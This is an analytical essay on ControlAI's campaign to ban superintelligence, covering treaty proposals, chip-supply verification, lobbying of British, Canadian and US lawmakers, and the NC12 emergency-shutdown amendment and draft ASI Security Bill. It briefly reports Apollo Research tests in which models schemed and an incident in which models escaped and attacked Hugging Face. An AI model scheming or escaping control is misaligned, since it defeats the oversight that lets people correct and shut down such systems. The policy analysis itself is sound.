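If Phases 0 and 1 worked, the world would have about 20 years to learn how to build powerful AI safely. Phase 2, Flourishing, aims for "transformative AI", which could automate much of human work but would stay under human control. Miotti said explicitly that he did not mean superintelligence.

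Miotti would start with a science of intelligence. AI companies already use scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's general performance from the computing power and data used to train it. He objected that these are observed patterns without a theory behind them. Developers cannot use them to predict when a model will be able to write code as well as a professional, or to persuade people. He also thinks that most benchmarks reveal little, because they rank AI models against each other. He would rather know whether a model could do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. Governments would begin with rough comparisons of this kind, improve them, and build a theory on the results. Regulators could then limit intelligence directly instead of using computing power as a proxy.

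The host doubted that science works in this order. Engineers built steam engines, watched some fail, and improved them long before anyone had a full theory. Miotti replied that people can learn from an exploding factory or a crashed plane because most of humanity survives it. He added that the makers of the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere, because they had a theory of nuclear physics. This is a good reason to want a theory before building superintelligence, but it does not make 20 years a realistic time to find one. Psychologists have tested human intelligence for more than a century and still disagree about what their tests measure.

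Phase 2 would also require AI that is safe by design. Developers would write a formal specification, a mathematically exact statement of what a system must and must not do, and prove that the system meets it. Engineers already do this for some software in military helicopters and nuclear plants. Miotti would begin with proofs about core components under stated assumptions, such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access. He pointed to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as a sign that AI could speed up the work. He also pointed to research on specification languages at ARIA, a British government funding agency. AI can help most with the proofs. Writing the specification is harder because nobody knows how to define "harm to people" as exactly as a helicopter's maximum rotor speed.

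Miotti did not expect Phase 2 to settle every question about AI. He wanted people to decide through democratic debate which jobs to leave to humans, whether to automate any part of politics, and how to share the wealth. His earlier proposals are clearer than the 2024 summary about who may lift the restrictions.

### What changed after 2023

The international part of the plan grew out of Miotti's work in late 2023. In October he and his co-authors proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) The same month, *Taking control* combined MAGIC with a global compute cap and a rule that developers must show their systems are safe before running critical experiments. That rule is an early version of the 2024 plan's safety case. In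 November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the cap into a draft treaty of 14 articles.

| | MAGIC | Compute-cap treaty | A Narrow Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build the most advanced AI | One international laboratory | Nobody, until an agency lifts the cap | GUARD, but not superintelligence |
| Limit for everyone else | A cap on training compute, with no figure given | 10^24 FLOP | Four safety conditions, with licences for large models |
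| Who checks | Cloud companies and member states | Each state reports on itself; an agency would follow | The Commission and member states |
| What would permit more powerful AI | Proof that the laboratory's existing models are safe | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build it safely | A science that can measure and predict what AI can do |

The 2024 plan kept the treaty's joint laboratory and its focus on computing power, but added other tests. It is also more permissive about current models. The treaty would have banned the development and use of any system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and outside estimates commonly put GPT-4, which was already on sale, at about 20 times that. ControlAI's later brief requires only a licence, and only above 10^25 FLOP.

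On superintelligence itself, however, the 2024 plan is stricter than the earlier proposals. Miotti's treaty would have let the agency lift the cap once it could safely build superintelligence. The same agency would have researched how to control such systems, so it would have judged its own work. MAGIC had a similar weakness, since its scientists would have moved on to more capable models after proving their earlier ones safe. The 2024 plan separates the inspectors from the laboratory and stops short of superintelligence. The Commission would be the natural body to decide when GUARD may go further, but a state would want that in writing before it signed.

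The treaty also needs much more work before governments could sign it. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but companies do most of their training with numbers shorter than 32 bits, so the definition, read literally, would exclude most of a modern training run. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. The inspections would depend on a protocol that members would still have to negotiate.

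### Could China take part?

ControlAI's general brief calls for "independent national AI regulators". Such a regulator is implausible in China, where the Communist Party has authority over the courts and ministries, and no official could stop a project that the Party's leaders wanted.

The objection is stronger against the brief than against the treaty. A regulator needs independence partly to resist pressure from companies, and China's government has more power over its companies than most governments do. The other danger is that a government decides to race. No domestic regulator is likely to prevent that, in China or in the United States, where the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". Other countries would have to rely on foreign inspectors and their own intelligence services, as they do with nuclear weapons. ControlAI would therefore lose little by dropping the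 word "independent" from what it asks of China.

The evidence on whether China would want a treaty is more encouraging than the usual talk of a race suggests. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of a race. But a state would want to hide a programme like this, so its public behaviour is limited evidence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

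### A country that stays out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has the most developed reply to the objection that one country outside the treaty could defeat it. Its researchers drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades. They argue that not every country has to join, though they accept that a single reckless project could undo everyone else's caution, and that if the leading country stopped alone, the second would catch up and carry on.

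The argument depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them in a couple of plants, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Two Korean companies and one American company supply most of the memory the chips need. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to sell any of this to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would gather their own chips in monitored clusters so that outsiders could not rent them over the internet.

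The coalition would also forbid its citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and a scientist who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, while those that refused would face import bans on their AI services. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would move from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. In extreme cases, they could destroy the hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help disable its chip clusters, and would face the same measures if it then tried to build superintelligence.

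This largely answers the worry about small and medium-sized countries. A state that cannot buy or make advanced chips will struggle to train a leading model, and it would face opposition from both the United States and China. ControlAI can easily adopt this argument, because Miotti stressed the same narrow supply chain in the podcast and the MAGIC paper had already proposed export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

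The argument is much weaker for a treaty that lacks either the United States or China. Without the United States, the coalition would lose Nvidia and most of the leading AI companies. Without China, it would face a country that kept trying to copy each stage of the supply chain, which MIRI says China is already doing, though slowly. The threat of force is also credible mainly against weak countries, because using force on China or the United States would risk nuclear war, the danger Miotti gave as the reason to cooperate. So on MIRI's argument, ControlAI would need to persuade those two governments and a few allies that control parts of the supply chain, rather than every government. Britain isn't one of the two, and MIRI's list of companies that could choke off the supply includes no British ones, so ControlAI's success in Westminster would matter only if it helped to change minds in Washington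 and Beijing.

MIRI's agreement would also ban the most dangerous AI research, with auditors placed in some organisations and interviews with their researchers. A Narrow Path has no such ban. It would stop AI systems from doing AI research, but people could continue to look for training methods that need fewer chips. A reader of the plan's announcement called this its main weakness, since inspecting large data centres does little to stop better algorithms. MIRI's ban would close this gap, but democracies would have to police what scientists study and publish, which many people who would accept limits on data centres would resist.

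### Could inspectors keep up?

Better algorithms are also the main reason to doubt that verification would last. Rendall and colleagues ask whether inspectors could verify a ban at all, and whether states would accept the monitoring it requires. Even if both were true, they expect that developers could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

The thresholds would have to fall as methods improved, and each cut would give inspectors more to find. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets the threshold for monitoring a cluster at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit into two ordinary AI servers. Those chips would take about 20 years to complete a training run that requires a licence under ControlAI's brief, while the largest data centre that the brief leaves unlicensed would take about three years. MIRI's threshold therefore leaves much less room to cheat, but two hidden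 servers are far harder to find than a hall full of them.

The podcast's host suggested that someone could also cheat by spreading a million chips over a hundred sites. Miotti expected the slow links between sites to hold such a project back, and a good monitoring system to detect it. That is plausible for a project that needs so many chips and so much power. Verification therefore looks workable for the largest projects today, but likely to get harder as training methods improve. MIRI also concludes that verification will get harder with time, and urges governments to start building the coalition now.

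### Who would control the laboratory?

Miotti conceded that whoever controls transformative AI will have enormous economic and military power. His safeguard is GUARD, which would commit its members to sharing the benefits. But a country can receive new medicines from a laboratory without any say over what the laboratory builds next. The MAGIC paper considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and noted that this would make security and control harder.

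Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* runs into the same conflict. It favours a temporary monopoly, which would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments, but it also opposes any single country controlling superintelligence, because of the risk of a world dictatorship. Whether a joint project avoids that risk depends on its voting rules. Belfield expects governments to move towards international control in steps, ending with a US-led partnership of American allies that would train the most advanced models. That would be easier to set up than GUARD, but it would give one country the leading role.

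*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes concentrating most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites under an international organisation. Member states could stop the organisation's work by means ranging from a collective off-switch to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state. This would protect them better than a promise to share benefits, but it also means that one suspicious government could attack the laboratory all the others depend on.

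MIRI's agreement avoids part of the problem by halting work on superintelligence instead of moving it to a shared laboratory. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would still have to run the halt, approving inspections and setting policy by unanimous vote. The unanimity rule would prevent either country from using the council against the other, but it would also let each block inspections of its own data centres.

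## How does ControlAI win over a lawmaker, and does the method work outside Britain?

No government will sign a treaty like this unless its leaders see superintelligence as a threat to their own country. ControlAI tries to persuade them through its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking ability. The second is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the approach as "simple, obvious even" and invites any citizen or organisation to use it independently.

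In Britain, ControlAI has spent most of this effort on legislators. lgonza and a co-author assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum and found about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister from late 2024 to the end of 2025. AI companies and their allies had at least 530. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and they took many of their figures from ControlAI. ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office. Backbenchers are far easier to reach than ministers, so the plan relies on them to pressure the government later.

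### Why start with awareness?

Miotti and colleagues write that a country that banned superintelligence would have to slow its work on general-purpose AI, forgo economic and military advantages, and pay to get reluctant countries to join. They expect that officials will accept this only if they hear the demand from many sides, including colleagues, voters, the news and their own families, because a government can ignore a single small faction. The demand also has to be about extinction, because people who merely dislike AI may settle for weaker measures. For the same reason, ControlAI does not support moratoriums on building data centres.

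Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is that nobody has told decision-makers about the danger. Most of the lawmakers in more than 300 meetings had never heard of the 2023 statement or had anyone explain extinction risk to them. Miotti and colleagues blame experts who worry in private and use softer words in public. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. When a US senator asked whether he had meant the threat to jobs, Altman talked about employment and did not correct the senator.

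They also expect less conflict than in most political campaigns, because extinction would kill people of every party and country. That reasoning works for people who think extinction is likely. A lawmaker who thinks it very unlikely will still weigh it against hospitals and defence. Another might accept the danger and conclude that a friendly country should build superintelligence first.

A reader raised this second possibility in the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the LessWrong version of the plan. The reader wrote that Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei had all heard the warnings about AI and responded by founding companies to build it, and that governments would do the same for military power. A co-author replied that those men had simply carried on with their jobs as entrepreneurs or researchers, whereas democratic decisions involve many people, which favours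 caution. The reader answered that a politician's job is to get power. Other commenters brought up nuclear weapons, which governments first raced to build and later agreed to limit. On ControlAI's view, governments could not follow that precedent with superintelligence, because nobody would be left to negotiate the limits once it was built.

ControlAI organises the work as a sales funnel, with a number to raise at each stage. Miotti and colleagues wanted every successful briefing to produce a lasting result, and chose a signature on a public statement. An adviser can ask for it on the spot, anyone can count the total, and each new name makes the subject more respectable for the next lawmaker. They believe that even a recent graduate could be responsible for such a number and learn to raise it. The drawback is that counting signatures rewards staff for getting the easiest ones, since a member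 of the Welsh parliament adds as much to the total as a former cabinet minister.

### From a cold email to an amendment

The fullest account of the meetings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI who briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Roughly a third were MPs, a third peers and a third members of the devolved legislatures. The account gives a campaigner's view, with no lawmaker's version to compare it with, but García Martínez is frank about what goes wrong.

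García Martínez found that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians knew roughly as much about AI as someone who has tried ChatGPT for a speech and knows little else. A typical backbench MP has three to five staff, most of them busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has time to study the subject. ControlAI emails the MP to offer a briefing, and if there is no answer, the adviser sends repeated reminders. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but that was slow, and cold emails worked better than expected. Nobody complained about the reminders, and a few people were grateful for them.

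When an MP agrees to a 45-minute meeting, two people from ControlAI usually come, having looked up what the MP has said in Parliament about AI. They begin by handing over the 2023 statement and its list of signatories. If they opened with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, the MP would ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. They explain who Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are (Hinton is a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about the risks) and point out the heads of the leading AI companies. One parliamentarian noticed Bill Gates on the list.

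To explain why these people are worried, the adviser tells the MP that companies train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, or, in ControlAI's phrase, that "AI is grown, not built". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that people understand perhaps 3% of how the systems work. The adviser then says that companies are building agents that act by themselves, and describes tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which leading models schemed. García Martínez recommends short, vivid points, because an MP who signs will have to defend the decision later without an adviser present.

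The adviser also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them, and asks why AI developers should be exempt. This is probably the most useful argument in the briefing, because an MP can accept it without believing that extinction is likely. However, it supports safety tests and licences rather than a ban, since governments don't ban bridges because some might fall down.

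Some parliamentarians suspect that the company heads are exaggerating the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that independent scientists say the same, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. That is good evidence that the fear is sincere, though it could still be mistaken. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, and the adviser asked whether boards always prevent harm. Others assume that a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. The adviser explains that it only needs to work out that its developer's preferred strategy isn't the best one for its own goal.

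Other listeners are harder to persuade. A member of one parliamentarian's staff said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. García Martínez thinks concrete examples of worrying AI behaviour only partly help to persuade such people. Some lawmakers despair, saying that governments can't even get videos of suicides off the internet. The adviser responds that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act before then.

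A Labour MP may also find it reassuring that a Labour minister has made the same point. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing oversight of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Newspaper cuttings help too, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them. At the end of the briefing, the adviser asks the MP to support the campaign statement and to suggest a colleague who might want one.

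Parliamentarians are polite, so García Martínez ignores compliments and looks for actions, such as a signature, an introduction or an offer to host an event. By May 2025, about one in three of the parliamentarians ControlAI had met had agreed to sign. A lawmaker who signs lets ControlAI put their name and photograph on its website.

ControlAI then hopes the MP will say something in public. It counts spoken or written declarations in which a lawmaker it has briefed refers to extinction from AI or to preventing superintelligence. The British total was 21 when the campaign had 120 supporters, so at least 99 supporters had made no declaration that ControlAI counted. The last stage is parliamentary action, such as NC12, the March 2026 amendment on emergency shutdowns that ControlAI helped to draft.

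### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

The British campaign statement commits its signatories to very little. It reports what scientists and company heads have said about extinction, and that report is accurate whether or not the signatory agrees with them. Its only direct claim about superintelligence concerns national and global security. Signatories do not endorse a ban, a treaty, a licensing threshold or a date, and they don't have to agree on which systems are the "most powerful".

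ControlAI does not always describe its supporters so carefully. In its description of the DIP, it describes them as "recognizing extinction risks from AI". Many of them probably do, but the statement doesn't require it. García Martínez writes that they acknowledged "the concern" that AI poses an extinction risk, which matches the text. In its impact report, ControlAI (2026) says they recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security, which is also fair.

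Because the statement is mild, people of any party can easily sign it, and its praise for medical AI protects them from accusations of opposing technology. The signatories ControlAI names range from John McDonnell, on the left of the Labour Party, to Sir Desmond Swayne, on the right of the Conservatives. They include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, and the bishops of Oxford and Hereford. Some of these people would not have signed a demand for a worldwide ban. Yet García Martínez recalls people telling ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

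Asking for so little has two drawbacks. Binding regulation could easily turn out to be one of the half-measures that Miotti and colleagues warn against, and the public can confuse regulation with prohibition. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quoted the statement's request for regulation and, in the next paragraph, Miotti's call to prohibit superintelligence. A hurried reader might think the lawmakers had asked for a prohibition. ControlAI does not hide its larger aim from signatories, since it advertises its draft AI bill on the same web page as their names.

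### How the list grew

The number of British supporters rose quickly at first and later slowed.

| Date | UK supporters |
|---|---|
| Less than three months after the start | More than 20 |
| Early November 2025 | 85 |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 |
| December 2025 | More than 100 |
| January 2026 | More than 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | More than 125 |

In its November posts, ControlAI (2025) reported five new supporters in less than a week, the last of them the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith. The campaign gained nearly eight supporters a month over its first 11 months and about five a month between December 2025 and May 2026. It seems to have added few over the summer.

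The slowdown matters because Miotti expects support to compound. The more lawmakers sign, he argues, the easier it becomes to get meetings and signatures from the rest. If that were the strongest influence, the monthly gain should have risen. The slowdown has innocent explanations, since the most sympathetic lawmakers probably signed first and staff turned some of their attention to amendments and debates in 2026. Still, the figures look more like a campaign working through a limited pool of willing lawmakers than one that is speeding up.

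On 5 May, ControlAI had 32 supporters in the devolved legislatures: 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Welsh parliament and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, so some of the 25 Scottish and Welsh supporters may no longer be in office.

### How many did the meetings persuade?

lgonza and the co-author write that the 125 signatories came from more than 160 meetings, and give a conversion rate of about 48.5%. These figures don't fit together unless many people signed without being persuaded in a meeting:

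160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signatures from meetings

125 − 78 = 47 signatures by other routes

On this estimate, nearly two in five supporters came through routes other than meetings. At that rate of signatures per meeting, ControlAI would have needed about 258 meetings to get 125 signatures that way alone.

Multiplying 160 meetings by 48.5% gives about 78 signatures, but both inputs are approximate. "More than 160" is a minimum, and 180 meetings would give 87 signatures. But the total also includes at least one meeting with the prime minister's office, which could not sign, and may include repeat meetings with the same person. The 48.5% applies only to politicians who did not already support the cause before meeting ControlAI, so it cannot apply to every meeting. If the total is close to 160, then 78 is more likely to be too high than too low. Dividing 125 by 160 would suggest that 78% of meetings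 succeeded, which is certainly wrong.

The success rate seems to have improved. If one in three of García Martínez's first 70 briefings led to a signature, or about 23 in total, then about 60% of the later 90 would have had to succeed for all 160 to average 48.5%, unless some of the early group signed after May 2025. Better arguments and a longer list of names could have helped, as could introductions from earlier supporters, who would suggest colleagues likely to agree.

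Whatever the exact figure, it covers only lawmakers who accepted an invitation. ControlAI wrote to all UK lawmakers, well over 1,500 people across five chambers, and only about one in ten came to a meeting. Those who came were presumably more curious or more worried than the rest, so it would be a mistake to expect half of the others to sign if they met ControlAI too.

Of the 47 lawmakers who came by other routes, some signed by email and some in person before their meeting had begun, according to lgonza's assessment. ControlAI gained their support with little effort. But this is in tension with Miotti and colleagues' belief that a single honest conversation often brings people on board, because a large minority signed before any such conversation. They may have read the statement, thought it reasonable and seen colleagues' names on it.

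### Letters, polls and videos

ControlAI also asks the public to write to lawmakers. Its website has a tool that prepares a message in a minute or two, and it organises local groups called Citizens Chapters for people who want to do more. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. That is about five per person, partly because Americans can each write to two senators and a representative.

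Emails from supporters had little direct effect on British signatures. About a quarter of the 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list live in the UK, and according to lgonza's assessment they sent more than 10,000 emails. These led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI tells visitors to its home page that lawmakers support the campaign "in part" because of thousands of messages from people like them, but the estimate suggests that this part is small. Letters may also make MPs more willing to accept a briefing, which an estimate of direct effects would miss.

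ControlAI also uses opinion polls to show lawmakers that its position is popular. Its polling with YouGov found that 79% of the British public supported a UK regulator for AI and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. García Martínez says that most parliamentarians received the poll well, though some care about polls much more than others. Polls often find high support for making a powerful industry prove that its products are safe. These percentages are a poor guide to how many people would change their vote over the issue, which is what a cautious MP would most want to know.

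To reach a wider audience, ControlAI briefs journalists and online video creators and helps them with material. It credits this work with 18 media publications and 14 videos up to January 2026. The creators had more than 20 million subscribers combined, a measure of potential audience that double-counts anyone who follows two of the channels. ControlAI does not state in its summary of the year whether it paid the creators.

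Miotti and colleagues think the average person must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. By that standard, most viewers of 14 videos spread over many channels would see the message too few times to remember it. With a budget of $50 million a year, they would expect to buy around two billion ad views, enough to show one message ten times to 200 million people.

### Canada

Canada is ControlAI's best evidence that the method works outside Britain. Samuel Buteau, a ControlAI employee, leads the work there. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators, about a quarter of the federal Parliament, in just over nine months. Buteau briefed 34 in February 2026 alone.

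The public statement is also much stronger than the British one. ControlAI asks Canadian lawmakers to agree that their country should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, which goes further than asking for better safety tests. The text compares the extinction risk with nuclear war and defines superintelligence in the same words as the British cybersecurity amendment.

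The campaign launched in 2026 with the backing of 33 politicians from several parties, according to the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who knows Buteau. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that the launch came a few days before the federal government published its national AI strategy, which was a good time to get ministers' attention.

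The 33 come from only 13 entries on ControlAI's list. In one, Martin Champoux signs for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025. The other 12 are eight MPs and four senators, including the former Liberal ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. Counting only individual signatures, about one in ten of the Canadians briefed signed. Counting every Bloc MP raises this to just over a quarter. Both figures are well below the British rate of nearly one in two.

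The stronger wording is the obvious explanation, and it supports the idea that more lawmakers will sign a mild statement. Timing may also explain the difference, since British lawmakers had more than a year to decide and Canadians had less. But 12 people who have asked for a prohibition may be more useful to ControlAI than several times as many who have asked for regulation, and ControlAI won over a whole party at once, which it never did in Britain.

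Buteau had no experience in policy, so Miotti and colleagues call Canada the best proof that ordinary staff can repeat their results. But Buteau had spent more than ten years in AI research and had worked directly with Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. A Canadian senator has good reason to listen to a former colleague of the country's best-known AI scientist. Canada doesn't show whether a recent graduate with a script could get the same results, which would be a much harder test of the method.

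Buteau seems to follow the rule about extinction. Demski, who admits to trusting Buteau a good deal, says Buteau always focuses on the risk of extinction and once worked to persuade a politician not to mix it up with other concerns about AI.

ControlAI also appeared before two committees in each house of Canada's Parliament. Connor Leahy told the House of Commons ethics committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. Gabriel Alfour, who testified with him, said he had helped found ControlAI. Miotti spoke to the same committee in March 2026, and Leahy addressed a Senate committee in April. Other witnesses came from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which share many of ControlAI's views. ControlAI says its work led to these hearings. They might have happened anyway, since committees in many countries were studying AI by then, but the number of witnesses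 who spoke about extinction suggests that ControlAI's briefings at least influenced whom the Canadian committees invited.

### Germany and the United States

ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. It reports that the total number of lawmakers it had briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 in roughly the first two months of 2026. Most must have been Canadian, given Buteau's pace. ControlAI's German campaign page lists one supporter, the politician Matthias David Mieves. The page looks unfinished, because it still contains a call for Canada to negotiate the treaty. ControlAI has barely begun asking Germans for signatures, so one supporter is little evidence of how they would respond.

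The United States matters far more, since no treaty would hold without it. By spring 2026, with little more than one full-time employee on the work, ControlAI had briefed 18 of the 535 voting members of Congress in person, as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices. Staff can pass on an argument but cannot commit their employer to anything. ControlAI has collected more messages from the public in the United States than in Britain, over 195,000 by its latest American count, but it has no American list of supporters to compare with the British and Canadian ones.

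Miotti and colleagues say that $50 million a year would pay for about 18 advocates in Washington, enough in principle to meet every member of Congress within three to six months. Their own results suggest it would take longer. They write that roughly one employee met 18 members in five months. At that rate, 18 employees would need about eight months to meet all 535. According to lgonza's assessment, meeting those 18 members took 1.2 employees nine months, and at that rate 18 employees would need about a year and a half. Miotti and colleagues concede that they may often have to meet staff instead of members.

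A LessWrong reader asked Miotti how well the third, fourth and fifth American employees would do. Miotti expected each to do at least as well as their predecessors had at the same stage, because they would inherit a tested briefing and could point to dozens of British supporters. A congressional aide who has never heard of ControlAI may take a meeting more seriously on learning that a former British defence secretary supports it. But members of Congress constantly hear that America must beat China, and support from British backbenchers does not rebut that argument. Of two state-level politicians Demski had talked to about AI, one seemed sensible and open to the argument, while the other was worried about America winning the race.

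Some American lawmakers have now gone further than ControlAI asks its British supporters to go. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). ControlAI had been briefing Congress for over a year by then, but so had other groups. We would need to know whether Sanders or his staff attended one of ControlAI's briefings before crediting them for the bill.

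## What would the laws that ControlAI drafted do?

ControlAI's role in two British proposals is much better documented than any role it had in the Sanders bill. It worked with Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, on NC12, an amendment that would allow a minister to shut down data centres in an emergency. It also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (ASI Security Bill), which Sobel took to the Commons in September 2026. The bill would make it a crime to build superintelligence in Britain. NC12 deals with an AI that is already doing damage, while the bill also covers research that might produce a superintelligence, so it would affect AI companies much sooner than its title suggests.

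### NC12 and the emergency shutdown

NC12 would add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the security of the computer networks behind essential services such as power and water. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) proposed that regulations could let the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. If Parliament passed the clause, ministers would still have to write those regulations before anyone could order a shutdown under them, and NC12 does not oblige ministers to write them.

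The minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that there was an emergency. An emergency exists when important computer networks have been compromised, an AI system running in a data centre caused or contributed to this, and the result poses a "catastrophic risk". That means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national defence or intelligence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The AI does not have to act on its own, so a gang that used a chatbot to break into hospital networks could create an emergency if the harm was large enough.

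Suppose several water companies use the same AI system to control their pumps, and it malfunctions and cuts off millions of homes. The minister could order the data centre running the system to stop running it, or to shut down altogether. Within seven days the minister would have to explain the order to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. To prepare for such orders, operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures and award compensation.

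The definition of an emergency covers only AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services, so it excludes a model that a company is still testing. OpenAI's models escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If a model still in testing escaped and attacked the power grid, NC12, read literally, would not let the minister shut down the data centre it came from. The minister also could not shut down a data centre abroad.

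NC12 mentions superintelligence only as an example of a wider class of AI, so ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* overstates when it says that NC12 "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so. The word appears only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an emergency. One such cause is the arrival of AI that could endanger national security by itself, evade human control and destabilise relations between countries, and NC12 gives "superintelligent AI" as an example. The shutdown power does not depend on whether an AI is superintelligent. A minister could shut down a fairly ordinary AI that was wrecking the power grid, but not a superintelligence that had so far done no harm. The wording was the same when the Commons debated the bill on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

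### Which version of the ASI Security Bill?

UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's Ten Minute Rule motion, titled "Artificial superintelligence", on the Commons agenda for 8 September. The government had already ruled out supporting a ban but was exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

ControlAI had finished a draft by May, written with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill that Sobel introduced appears to be nearly the same. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft's except for "capability" in place of "capabilities". Its summary of the offences, the precursors and the treaty duty also fits the draft. But ControlAI published a text of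 the proposed law around 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and it may have revised other clauses over the summer. The details and clause numbers below come from the May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has 42 clauses.

### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

Clause 3 defines superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

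This definition is easier to apply than ControlAI's others. A court could not easily decide whether a machine was more intelligent than all of humanity, but it could hear evidence from generals and security officials about whether they could stop the machine. The definition also covers a system that is very good at hacking but poor at everything else, which a test of general intelligence would miss.

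The drawback is that some of the verbs describe things criminals already do, such as circumventing the police. An AI that helped a gang evade detectives and cripple the banks might meet the definition, though it would be nowhere near able to overpower humanity. Unlike the phrase in NC12, clause 3 does not require the system to act on its own, so a prosecutor could argue that a powerful hacking tool under full human control was a superintelligence. A judge would probably look to the Act's title and purpose and resist that reading, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding the word "independently", which the draft already defines for other purposes.

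### The precursors

Most of the draft bill's practical effect comes from its rules on precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would regulate all three. ControlAI's earlier brief gave that job to the AI Security Institute, which would have used a licensing system. The bill has no licensing system, but the Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority.

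Precursor resources are measurable inputs that are essential to building superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list compute as one and could add others. Designated suppliers, starting with those that have a large share of the national market, would record who their customers were, how much compute each got and, if known, what it was for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of using its chips to commit an offence would have to report the suspicion, much as banks must report suspected money laundering. The draft does not limit how much compute anyone may use, so it has no FLOP threshold that could go out of date.

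Precursor skills are abilities that suggest an AI is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining money or credit
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

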